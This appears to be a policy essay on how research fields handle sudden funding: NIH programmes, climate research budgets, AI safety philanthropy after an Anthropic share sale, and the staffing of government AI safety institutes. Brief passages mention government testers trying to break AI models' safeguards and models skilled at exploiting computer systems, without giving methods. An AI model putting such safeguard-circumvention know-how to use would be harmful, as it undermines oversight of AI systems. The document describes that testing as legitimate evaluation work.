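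NIH officials defended the programme. Walter Koroshetz, one of its co-chairs, conceded in a STAT article reposted by Awesome Capital (2022) that starting enrolment "took way too much time", but said that the NIH had set up the study much faster than it usually does. In *Long-Covid Patients Are Frustrated That Federal Research Hasn’t Found New Treatments*, the agency told KFF Health News that it had to understand the biology before it could find treatments. In 2024, when it announced another $515 million over four years, the NIH said that years of research on ME/CFS and similar conditions had not identified their mechanisms.

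The NIH's argument on this last point is partly circular, since the NIH itself had decided how little to spend on ME/CFS. Even so, the specialists had no proven treatment for RECOVER to adopt. They could offer knowledge of what not to do and advice on which drugs to try first.

The Sick Times' *Why are RECOVER’s first round of Long COVID clinical trials failing?* (2026) reported in June that the first trials with results were failing. Different leaders might have failed too, because the illness is hard to treat, but the delay is easier to blame on the programme's design. The NIH announced the programme's first four clinical trials in July 2023, 31 months after Congress approved the money. By then, the NIH had committed nearly all of it, and most Americans no longer considered the coronavirus a top priority.

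### What newcomers bring and what they change

The strongest reason for a small field to want outsiders is the credibility they can bring. Leora Horwitz, one of RECOVER's leaders, told MuckRock for *They bungled it* that RECOVER's much-criticised working definition of long COVID had helped convince doctors that the condition was "a legitimate syndrome". ME/CFS specialists had sought that recognition for their own patients for decades. AI safety gained credibility in 2023 when Yoshua Bengio, already well known for mainstream research on neural networks, turned to the risks of AI. Governments then chose him to lead their expert report, a job that would have been harder for a lifelong specialist in AI risk to get.

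Insiders who complain about dilution may also be protecting their position. Myers cites work showing that when a scientist dies unexpectedly, researchers from neighbouring fields move into the subject, perhaps because the scientist had been keeping them out. Some of the people a field would have turned away may be good researchers.

The worry that a field will lose its original questions is harder to dismiss. If 300 newcomers join 100 insiders and funders pick reviewers in proportion, insiders will have a quarter of the seats on the panels that decide what the field studies. Newcomers from nearby subjects are the easiest to recruit because they have to change the least, so they are also the most likely to continue with their old questions under a new name. This could be happening in AI safety, where outsiders write most of the recent conference papers, but a count of papers doesn't measure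 how many address severe harm.

A small field would do better to ask for a say in choosing the questions and reviewing the proposals than for seats on an advisory committee, which did not protect ME/CFS specialists. Funders could also pay scientists to learn a new field before expecting results from them. Myers was surprised that almost no major funder offers a grant for this. Scientists who want to change their laboratory's focus have to learn the new subject while working on something else, or promise results in it before they know it.

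## Spending new money

Funders who pay scientists to learn a new subject must be willing to wait for results. But during a burst of attention, money often comes with a deadline. When a legislature votes a large sum for the coming year, the field has to decide how fast to grow.

### The price of speed

Suppose an institute wants to grow from 100 staff to 200, and its adjustment cost in any year is the square of the number of people it adds. Hiring all 100 in one year costs 100 × 100, or 10,000 units. Hiring 20 a year for five years costs 20 × 20, or 400 units, each year and 2,000 in total. In general, adding G people in n equal yearly steps costs n × (G/n)², or G²/n, so taking twice as long halves the total cost.

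The square is a convenient assumption, but economists have reasons to expect something like it. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, argue that building five laboratories at once probably causes more than five times the disruption of building one. In a small field, senior staff also have less time for each recruit as the number of recruits grows.

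Political support may not last five years, though. If the burst lasts two years and hiring stops when it ends, the three plans below look quite different. Recruits start work at the beginning of each year.

| Plan | Staff after two years | Extra staff-years of work by then | Adjustment cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at once | 200 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 50 a year | 200 | 150 | 5,000 |
| 20 a year | 140 | 60 | 800 |

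The slowest plan costs by far the least per staff-year, but it leaves the institute at 140 people. Hiring everyone at once, rather than over two years, adds 50 staff-years for an extra 5,000 units, or 100 units per staff-year. That might be worth paying for people who will help a minister write a law, but it would be silly for people starting a ten-year survey.

Freeman and Van Reenen concede in a footnote that a sudden jump in spending is best when most of the cost is fixed and irreversible, because working slowly then saves nothing. They think this is a poor description of research as a whole. They also leave out any special benefit from early results, which matters most to a field receiving sudden attention. Their argument for gradual growth is therefore strongest for a government that expects its interest in the subject to last.

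An institute can avoid much of the conflict if its funder lets it save the money for later. Private donors can do this, but governments that budget one year at a time usually don't.

### The NIH doubling

In 1998, members of both parties in Congress wanted to double the NIH's budget over ten years. The government did it in five, raising spending from about $14 billion to $27 billion by 2003. Adjusted for general inflation, spending rose 76%, compared with 40% over the previous decade. Biomedical research was already a large field with an enormous grant system, so its troubles came more from the speed of the increase than from inexperience.

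Evidence that the money produced extra research is hard to find. Sachs (2007), in *Is the NIH budget saturated?*, counted papers from American laboratories in a large database and saw no jump when the money arrived. The number of papers with the keyword "neuron" grew by 2.9% a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6% a year from 1999 to 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen add that biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific articles between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the basic research budget rose.

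Counting papers is a crude test. Sachs could not tell whether the papers had improved, and his data ended two years after the doubling was complete. He argued that any delay between money and results would have to be longer than ten years, but his data covered too short a period to show this. Freeman and Van Reenen are more careful, saying that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling and claiming only that the figures are consistent with a slower rise in funding producing more.

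The budget grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, then stopped growing. By 2007 it was 6.6% below its 2004 level after inflation, and forecasters expected it to be 13.4% below by 2009.

Even a budget that merely levels off can hurt people who have just trained. Freeman and Van Reenen explain why with a standard equation for capital investment, applied to scientists:

- K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

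Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists doing research and 5% leave each year. It needs 50 newly trained recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 scientists in five years by adding 100 a year, it needs 150 recruits in the first year and 170 in the fifth. Once it stops growing, it needs only 75 a year, so more than half of the openings disappear in a single year even though the field is larger than it has ever been.

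Many of the recruits to biomedical research were postdocs, who hold a doctorate and work in a senior scientist's laboratory. Their numbers rose quickly during the doubling, while the number of scientists leading laboratories barely changed. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20–30% of the larger group in the 2000s could expect to get one.

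Scientists also had to work harder for each grant. Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH cut the number of new awards by 20%, yet applications for them rose by 18%, and the success rate fell from 24% to 16%. Freeman and Van Reenen explain the extra applications with a small model. Let V be the value of a grant, c the cost of writing a proposal and p the chance that any one proposal succeeds. A scientist who can use only one grant gains pV − c from one proposal and p(2 − p)V − 2c from two. Writing the second is worthwhile when:

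- p(1 − p)V > c

If a grant is worth ten times the effort of writing a proposal, a scientist with a 90% chance of success should write only one. A second would raise the chance of winning at least one grant by 9 percentage points, less than the 10 needed to justify the effort. If the chance of success falls to 60%, a second proposal adds 24 points and is worth writing. Cutting grants can therefore make good scientists write more proposals, which their colleagues then have to review.

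Bigger grants did not solve this either. The National Science Foundation, which funds most other academic science, raised its average award by 72% between 1997 and 2006, partly so that scientists would spend less time applying. The number of awards grew by only 13% while proposals rose by more than half, so the success rate fell from 30% to 21%.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommend that governments choose a level of research spending relative to the size of the economy and move towards it steadily. Each grant could include a little extra money that universities would save to support researchers when budgets flatten, though they admit that the effect of such funds is hard to predict. They also recommend that funders choose the younger of two equally good applicants, who has more years left to use what the project teaches. Young researchers had been losing ground long before the NIH budget doubled.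 The average age of scientists winning their first major NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to 43 in 2005.

Fifteen years later, *Doubling Down* (Sampat, 2024) called the results of the doubling "mixed, at best". Sampat blames annual budgets for the pressure to spend quickly, and says the doubling did little about older faults, such as cautious reviewers and a bias against newcomers. He would accept another large rise if it came gradually and the NIH used some of it to test ways of choosing projects, perhaps with randomised trials. He says this view is partly instinct, but it fits the evidence that nobody knew which grants were worth making faster.

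Doubling the NIH budget so quickly was wasteful, but it may have been the only way to get the money. A ten-year plan begun in 1998 would have been half finished when the Bush administration froze the budget. Even with the fall forecast for 2009, the NIH would have had roughly 50% more purchasing power than in 1998. Steady growth at the previous decade's rate would have brought it to about 45% more, but with far less to spend in the years between.

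### Where the climate money went

The US government began a Global Change Research Program in 1989, within months of James Hansen's testimony. The National Academies Press gives a starting budget of $133.9 million for fiscal year 1989, and the figure for 1990 was about five times as large. Pennisi, in *1990 Budget Preserves Healthy Increase For Global Climate Change Research*, traced most of the rise to a wider definition. NASA had moved almost $500 million of its spending into the programme. Roger Pielke, a political scientist who wrote *Policy history of the US Global Change Research Program* (2000), describes the programme in a later essay for AEI, a Washington think tank, as a "roll-up" of what agencies were doing.

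Robert Corell, who helped write the research plan, said in The Scientist's *Billion-Dollar Budget For Global Change Means Big Boosts For NASA, NOAA, NSF* that the $375 million increase requested for 1991 was new money. By then the public was losing interest, but the budget kept rising.

| Fiscal year | Programme total ($ million) | NASA's part ($ million) | NASA's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 659 | 489 | 74% |
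| 1991 (requested) | 1,034 | 661 | 64% |
| 1993 (requested) | 1,372 | 891 | 65% |

Much of NASA's money was for the Earth Observing System, a series of satellites that would measure the land, oceans and atmosphere. The satellites were to begin operating by 1998, a decade after Hansen testified.

Economics received only $4.7 million in 1992, or 0.4% of the programme's budget. The Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences, which ran the programme, requested $12.7 million, or 0.9%, in *Our Changing Planet*, the official plan for 1993. The committee admitted that the few economists in the field were "spread very thin". They were answering policymakers' questions and putting off improvements to the models that the answers relied on. An extra $10 million a year would have been less than 1% of the programme's budget, though it might not have settled Washington's argument over the cost of cutting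 emissions.

The imbalance was partly deliberate. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Global Change Research and NASA's Earth Observing System* (1993), the programme's organisers left out research on reducing emissions and adapting to climate change because they wanted to keep science separate from policymaking. They gave those subjects to a working group that had no control over budgets and had disbanded by 1992. The office's *Preparing for an Uncertain Climate* (1993) concluded that the programme was scientifically sound but "largely ignores the behavioral, economic, and ecological aspects of environmental problems".

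Congress's usual way of setting budgets reinforced the pattern. Separate subcommittees set each agency's budget and seldom changed it by more than a few per cent a year. A 5% rise for NASA's part of the programme was worth about $46 million, while the same rise for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, was worth about $3 million. NOAA's programme received $67 million in 1993 after requesting $78 million, while NASA's received $921 million, more than it had requested. The two sets of figures come from different documents, so the comparison is approximate.

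Satellites also suit an organisation that has to spend a lot quickly. NASA had contractors, engineers and launch sites, and one contract could use up hundreds of millions of dollars without anyone having to recruit new climate economists. Cheaper work was harder to fund. Scientists at an Office of Technology Assessment workshop wanted more measurements from aircraft and the ground, partly to check the satellite data. These measurements would have cost up to a few tens of millions of dollars a year, but they had lacked both money and professional attention.

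Satellites were still a reasonable purchase. They cover the whole planet repeatedly, which ground stations cannot do, and governments needed to know whether the climate was changing before they would pay to do anything about it. The programme's fault was a lasting imbalance between satellites and other research. In the budget request for 2000, the USGCRP put 54% of its money into space-based observation and 46% into all other research.

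The 1990 law that made the U.S. Global Change Research Program permanent required it to give policymakers "usable information". *Usable information for policy* (Pielke, 1995) found that the programme had fallen short, and that the White House replaced its committee in 1994 partly for this reason. Pielke blames the way Congress wrote the law, the outlook of the people involved, and a post-war habit of funding science without planning how it would be used. The National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017) says that helping people make decisions later became more important to the programme, though understanding the Earth system still took the largest share of its budget.

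### Fortunes from AI companies

AI safety may soon have a similar problem with private money. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The sale raised about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's charitable parent, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

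Four months before the sale, Pierre Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, published a model of how much of this wealth might reach AI safety. It works like a funnel:

1. Start with the wealth. The model counts $221.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation and $78.3 billion for Anthropic's founders.
2. Estimate how much of it the owners can turn into cash each year, and how much of that they will give away.
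3. Keep only the part that would go to AI safety in a strict sense, leaving out other causes.
4. Compare the result with what the field could use well, given how many capable people it has.

In the central scenario, the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays level until 2035. The 2028 figure is 31 times Chuzeville's baseline of $0.22 billion for 2025. But the field could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028, or 4.2 times the baseline. Its capacity catches up in 2033, after about $20 billion has gone unspent.

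Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and some of the assumptions look doubtful. The founders' contribution of $3.68 billion a year is 4.7% of their pool. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. If the founders gave at that rate, nearly all their giving would have to go to AI safety, so the scenario must depend on them giving much faster. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, gives AI safety only 1.4% of its pool each year.

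Chuzeville's estimate of the founders' wealth is probably too low. Chuzeville says that each percentage point of Anthropic that the founders own adds about $326 million a year. This implies that they own about 11% and that each point is worth roughly $6.9 billion. At the price on the first day of trading, a point was worth $17.5 billion, or $14 billion if the founders keep a fifth. Doubling their contribution would raise the total to about $10.5 billion, or 48 times the baseline. The headline figure also excludes Anthropic's other employees, whose wealth Chuzeville puts at $10.9 billion and another estimate puts at $60 billion.

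But share prices move quickly. Anthropic's fell below the offer price within a week and was about 45% above it by 4 December, according to two reports in Fortune. Both donors' fortunes depend on what investors think of AI, so a crash would shrink both at the same time.

The most important assumption concerns the field itself. To go from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $6.84 billion in 2033, capacity has to grow by about 49% a year. The counts of AI safety staff in 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 40% a year overall and 26% for technical researchers. Changing only this rate gives quite different results:

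| Growth in usable spending after 2028 | First year the field can use all the money | Money unspent by then ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| About 49% a year (Chuzeville) | 2033 | 20 |
| 40% a year | 2034 | 26 |
| 26% a year | 2037 | 37 |

Spending can grow faster than staff because salaries rise and experiments use more computing. Spending growth is therefore a poor guide to the growth of sound research, as the NIH found.

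Unspent money can still be used later. If capacity kept growing at Chuzeville's rate, the field could finish spending the backlog in 2036. Many of these donors believe the most important decisions about AI will come before then, in which case the delay matters.

### Which baseline?

Another estimate puts giving to AI safety in 2026 at $1.6 billion, seven times Chuzeville's figure for 2025. One year of growth cannot explain the gap, since the model has only $0.41 billion arriving in 2027. The most likely reason is that Chuzeville counts AI safety strictly, while a broader count could include general work on AI policy, computer security and the social effects of AI. Including pledges that donors have not yet paid would also raise the total.

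The 31-fold rise is alarming partly because its starting point is so narrow. Measured against $1.6 billion instead, an income of $6.84 billion is a fourfold rise, which a field might manage in a few years. By that measure, the $0.92 billion that Chuzeville thinks the field could use well in 2028 would be less than it already receives. This doesn't prove that the field is already wasting money, because the two figures probably measure different things.

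### Who decides, and what the law allows

AI safety has an estimated 30 to 60 grantmakers to choose where the money goes. If each can investigate 25 grants a year and the average grant is $500,000, together they could give away between $375 million and $750 million a year, which is not far below Chuzeville's usable figure for 2028. To give away $6.84 billion with the same number of grants, the average grant would have to be between $4.6 million and $9.1 million.

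Large grants save grantmakers time, but few organisations in the field are big enough to use them. Donors could give lump sums to trusted researchers to distribute as smaller grants, although this would leave those researchers less time for supervision. Donors could also buy things that other industries already sell, such as computing power and advertising, as the climate programme did with satellites. An advertising agency can use $100 million this year, but it can't assess whether a model is safe.

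American tax law restricts how donors can use charitable money in politics. A charity may not support candidates for office, but it may lobby for or against laws within limits. A charity that chooses the standard formula can spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and a declining share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. It reaches that maximum at a budget of $17 million, so growing further doesn't raise its limit. Research on a policy question mostly falls outside the limit if it presents the evidence fairly. A different kind of nonprofit can lobby freely, but donors get no tax deduction for supporting it and can't give it money they have already put into a charitable fund.

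These rules steer new money towards research even if political work needs it more. A donor who thinks a testing law matters more than further research has to fund the campaign for it without the tax benefit, preferably before moving the shares into a charity.

Donors also have their own interests. In Chuzeville's central scenario, Anthropic's founders provide 54% of the money and the OpenAI Foundation provides the rest. Both would be paying for work on rules that could lower the value of their own companies. Even if neither interferes, an organisation that gets half its income from one company's founders may delay a report on that company. It could also be hard to find a large donor for proposals such as a pause in training, which would be expensive for both companies.

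Two rival companies are a better source of funding than one, because a group that annoys the first can still apply to the second. Rivalry among its sponsors protected the IPCC in a similar way, but those sponsors wanted different things, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both want to keep building AI. If donors sold their shares early and gave the proceeds to independent trustees, the conflict of interest would be weaker. The donors would also give up control and, if the shares kept rising, perhaps a good deal of money.

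### The case that the field spends too little

Many people in AI safety think it is too early to talk about the field having too much money. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety, argues that the field needs more donors because evidence increasingly supports worries about catastrophe that were once mostly theoretical. Funders also reject or overlook good projects for reasons that have little to do with quality. A foundation may be unable to fund political work, or may have nobody on staff who can judge unusual research. When a handful of funders supply most of the money, a project that all of them pass over has few other places to apply.

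*we need unhobbled donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also predicts a wave of money, but one that will arrive slowly and unevenly. It urges individual donors to give quickly now to neglected projects that the largest funders will avoid. The post predicts the timing confidently and the amounts less so.

This fits Chuzeville's model better than it first seems to. If costs rise with the square of each year's growth, starting two years sooner and spreading the same growth over seven years instead of five cuts the total cost by 29%. Money spent in 2027 on managers, grantmakers and people who can train others would also raise the amount the field could use in 2028. An early donor who pays for another hundred junior researchers, with nobody to supervise them, would mostly add to the number waiting for supervisors.

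People who say that a field needs more money often work for organisations that would receive it, and a large funder has its own reasons to want partners. But a field can be short of money for some things and unable to use it for others. In 1992, American climate research had over a billion dollars but too few economists to answer the government's questions.

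## Staffing government offices: AI institutes since 2023

In 1992, the economists could not keep up with questions from officials in Washington. But often nobody in a government knows enough about a small field to ask questions. Since 2023, Britain, the United States and the European Union have tried to fix this for AI by hiring their own specialists.

Such an office needs a mandate that makes it responsible for finding answers and lets other departments know that it is. It needs pay and hiring rules that let it recruit people whom companies also want. It also needs access to what it studies. Climate scientists could measure the air without anyone's permission, but a government can test an AI model before release only if the company that built it agrees. Finally, the officials who make decisions have to want the office's answer before they decide, because even excellent staff can't make up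 for a minister who has already decided.

### Three offices

Britain moved first, promising £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, a month after the open letter calling for a pause. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as chairman in June, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on such models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations to November 2023. The institute published its first results in May 2024, 13 months after the government announced the taskforce.

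The imaginary office described earlier needed 23 months to become useful, but UK AISI was testing models after seven. The government created it without legislation, which removed the first delay, and staffed it with people who already knew the work. According to UK AISI, its research leaders included people who had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The American institute started more slowly. The Biden administration announced it at the beginning of November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Congress gave it its first $10 million the following March. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to their models on 29 August 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, a wiki. It published its first evaluation,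 of an Anthropic model, on 19 November, and UK AISI lists that evaluation as joint work. Two months later President Trump revoked the executive order that had given the institute many of its tasks.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce told it to assess foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. It kept its unclassified testing for national security risks. Companies cooperate voluntarily. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, three leading laboratories had given CAISI access to models before and after release, and it could try to break their safeguards without violating the terms of service.

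The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024 to enforce the newly agreed AI Act. It planned for 140 staff, with a reported starting budget of about €46.5 million from existing programmes. The total somewhat overstates the number of safety staff, because only one of the office's five original units dealt with AI safety, while others promoted European AI or helped companies follow the law. The office's first major product, published in July 2025, was a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine those developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, a power that neither the British nor the American institute has.

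| Year | UK institute | US institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million promised; testing begins in November | Announced in November, with no budget of its own | Not yet created |
| 2024 | More than 30 technical staff by May | $10 million | 140 staff planned |
| 2025 | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | More than 125 staff |
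| 2026 | A further £120 million announced in October | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Power to fine model developers from August |

The American figures are for fiscal years, which begin in October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the extra £120 million. If spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's budget by about 60%.

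### What CAISI's tasks would cost

By the end of 2025 CAISI had seventeen tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the tasks related to preparing the government for advanced AI would cost at least $84 million a year. It put the money available in 2026 at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

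The think tank first estimated that each employee would cost about $350,000. It took $195,200, the highest salary on the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8, a figure from NIST's accounts, to cover benefits and running costs. It then estimated the staff needed for four kinds of work and added the rest of the office.

| Part of the estimate | $ million a year |
|---|---|
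| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | up to 32.0 |
| Total | up to 84.0 |

The first four parts add up to $52 million, enough for about 150 people. The stated rules then add one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, 10% for overheads, and a further 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. With one support worker for every six technical staff, the total is about $79 million, so the published figure probably includes a slightly larger support staff. Either way, the office would have between 170 and 190 people.

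The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI the money, so it had no reason to look for a low figure. It consulted evaluation organisations, which tend to think evaluation is important, and compared CAISI's staffing with the British institute's, so it isn't very surprising that its estimate was close to the British budget. It also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to testing as Britain does. That comparison is unhelpful because testing a model costs about the same whichever government does it.

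But some of the assumptions push the estimate down. It includes less than $6 million for computing, while the British institute has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. The whole estimate also depends on CAISI being able to hire about 150 specialists at well under half the salary METR offers for its best-paid posts.

A cheaper version, at $26 million, would run basic tests and do little with industry or other countries. The administration's request for 2027, written before the Mythos episode, was for $27 million. A bill to establish CAISI in law would allow $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also told Obernolte that CAISI could use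 more money. The serious disagreement was over whether to double its budget or increase it eight- to tenfold.

### The Mythos episode

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 started a second burst of official attention to AI. Both were much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and UK AISI counted their gains among the largest it had seen in this area. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. According to the Institute for Progress, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for protecting essential US systems, still had no access to Mythos weeks later.

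The government had created CAISI for this situation. That same month, Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became its director. The White House removed him after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the most detailed account of CAISI's part in the episode, attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

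On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had restricted CAISI, which had orders to stop publishing its findings. In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication where possible.

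In mid-June the government restricted Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, the main dispute was among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, apparently had less influence. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall met Anthropic and administration officials to discuss the technical questions, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

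The American government acted quickly on a dangerous capability. Export controls gave it the legal power to do so, and a small expert office had examined the model, but those experts don't appear to have had much effect on the decision.

Transformer is a sympathetic source. It relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and its main funder is the AI safety donor Coefficient Giving, whose head of public policy, Caleb Watney, co-founded the Institute for Progress. The two most useful accounts of CAISI's weakness therefore come from people who know each other well. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), separately confirms the turnover of directors and the halt to publication.

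CAISI has not stopped publishing entirely, however. NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which also covers a Chinese model, appeared the same month. NIST's news list includes an assessment of another Chinese model released in August, and guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training. Since the change of name in 2025, every assessment of a named model on that list has concerned a Chinese one. The halt may therefore have had less effect on what CAISI published than on what it might have said about Mythos. One argument for secrecy was that a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But nobody outside government can now check whether CAISI's judgement of American models was sound, or whether officials followed it.

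Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In late September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of a new era. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same duties as before, and the center's agreements with companies are still voluntary.

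A week later the president gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton's task force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, making its report due in early February 2027. By November the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that this will let politicians alter or bury findings, while others think it could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, because the arrangement gives CAISI the direct line to decision-makers that it lacked in June, but without a permanent head it is badly placed to resist pressure from the White House.

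### Why the British institute grew faster

According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, and the obvious explanation is money. At recent exchange rates, AISI's £66 million is eight to nine times CAISI's yearly $10 million, but only about six times the $15 million that includes the loan, which is why published comparisons give different ratios. The early money probably mattered most. Britain committed £100 million before it had a team, so Hogarth could recruit at once, while the American institute spent its first months without a budget.

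But the American government could have found more money without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress points to NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. The full $84 million would take about a ninth of the flexible part. Other NIST laboratories would reasonably have objected, but a determined Commerce Secretary could have moved at least some of the money, so CAISI's small budget partly reflected how much its superiors wanted it.

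Pay explains less of the difficulty in staffing these offices than it appears to. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, attributes the difficulty to low pay, slow hiring and rules that make recruits sell their shares in technology companies. An ordinary federal employee can earn at most $250,600 with bonuses, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. Kratsios gave Congress similar reasons and suggested recruiting experts for limited tours of duty.

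The British institute added a special allowance to civil-service pay for technical staff, and has advertised jobs at up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), slightly less than the American limit before bonuses. Because salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco, an AI engineer in California gives up more by joining the government. But American agencies can already skip much of the usual hiring procedure for AI jobs, and Tech Force, a new federal scheme for technologists, drew 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. CAISI employs Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Low pay makes recruitment harder, but it can't explain most of the gap.

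Legal status explains even less about growth. No law gave the British institute its powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, and that the minister began the answer by restating its commitment to scientific research. The EU office has by far the strongest legal position but has not clearly grown faster than the British institute. A statute would make it harder for an American administration to abolish CAISI or change its duties, and a settled future might help CAISI recruit, but the statute would not require a Treasury Secretary to read its reports.

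Political backing fits the evidence best, though three offices are too few to settle the matter. Sunak wanted results to show at a summit he was hosting, which gave officials a deadline. The Labour governments that followed kept the institute. Its technology chief, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI, so its findings could reach him quickly. On 30 November 2026 the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The same day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than humans could control it, and called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful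 systems.

American presidents and their staff have changed their minds about what the institute is for. It has been renamed twice, has had four heads or acting heads in the first eleven months of 2026, counting Burns, and now shares its mandate with other agencies. Its British counterpart also changed its name and directors, but with much less disruption, because the government kept wanting the same thing from it.

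Supporting AI testing was probably less politically risky in Britain than in the United States. Most of the models the British institute tests come from American companies, so British ministers have less to lose from annoying the developers. Britain also has less power over whether a model is released. Burnham can listen carefully to his experts and still be unable to block a model in California. The American government has that power, and it blocked a model without listening much to its experts.

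### What the field gives up

Many of the people who can staff these offices already work on AI safety elsewhere. The British institute has about 100 technical staff, equal to about a sixth of the 600 technical researchers counted in the field in 2025. If CAISI had 150 specialists, they would equal another quarter. Some of them would come from other professions, since CAISI also wants cybersecurity experts and biologists. But if Congress doubled or tripled the number of well-funded posts in one year, the shortage of supervisors that hiring managers described to MATS would presumably get worse.

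If ten of the 100 seniors in the earlier example moved to government and trained nobody, the field would be only about 6% smaller after four years than if they had stayed. But an institute with good senior staff would train its own recruits, which could make up the whole difference. AISI has also made its testing software free for anyone to use, and it is putting more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers.

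Whether the field gets a fair exchange depends largely on how much the office publishes. When a tester publishes a new way to get around a model's safeguards, the whole field learns from it. If the tester works at CAISI and the result is classified, the government gains but the rest of the field has to rediscover it. Model developers benefit in both cases if the testers tell them. According to Transformer, though, the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI.

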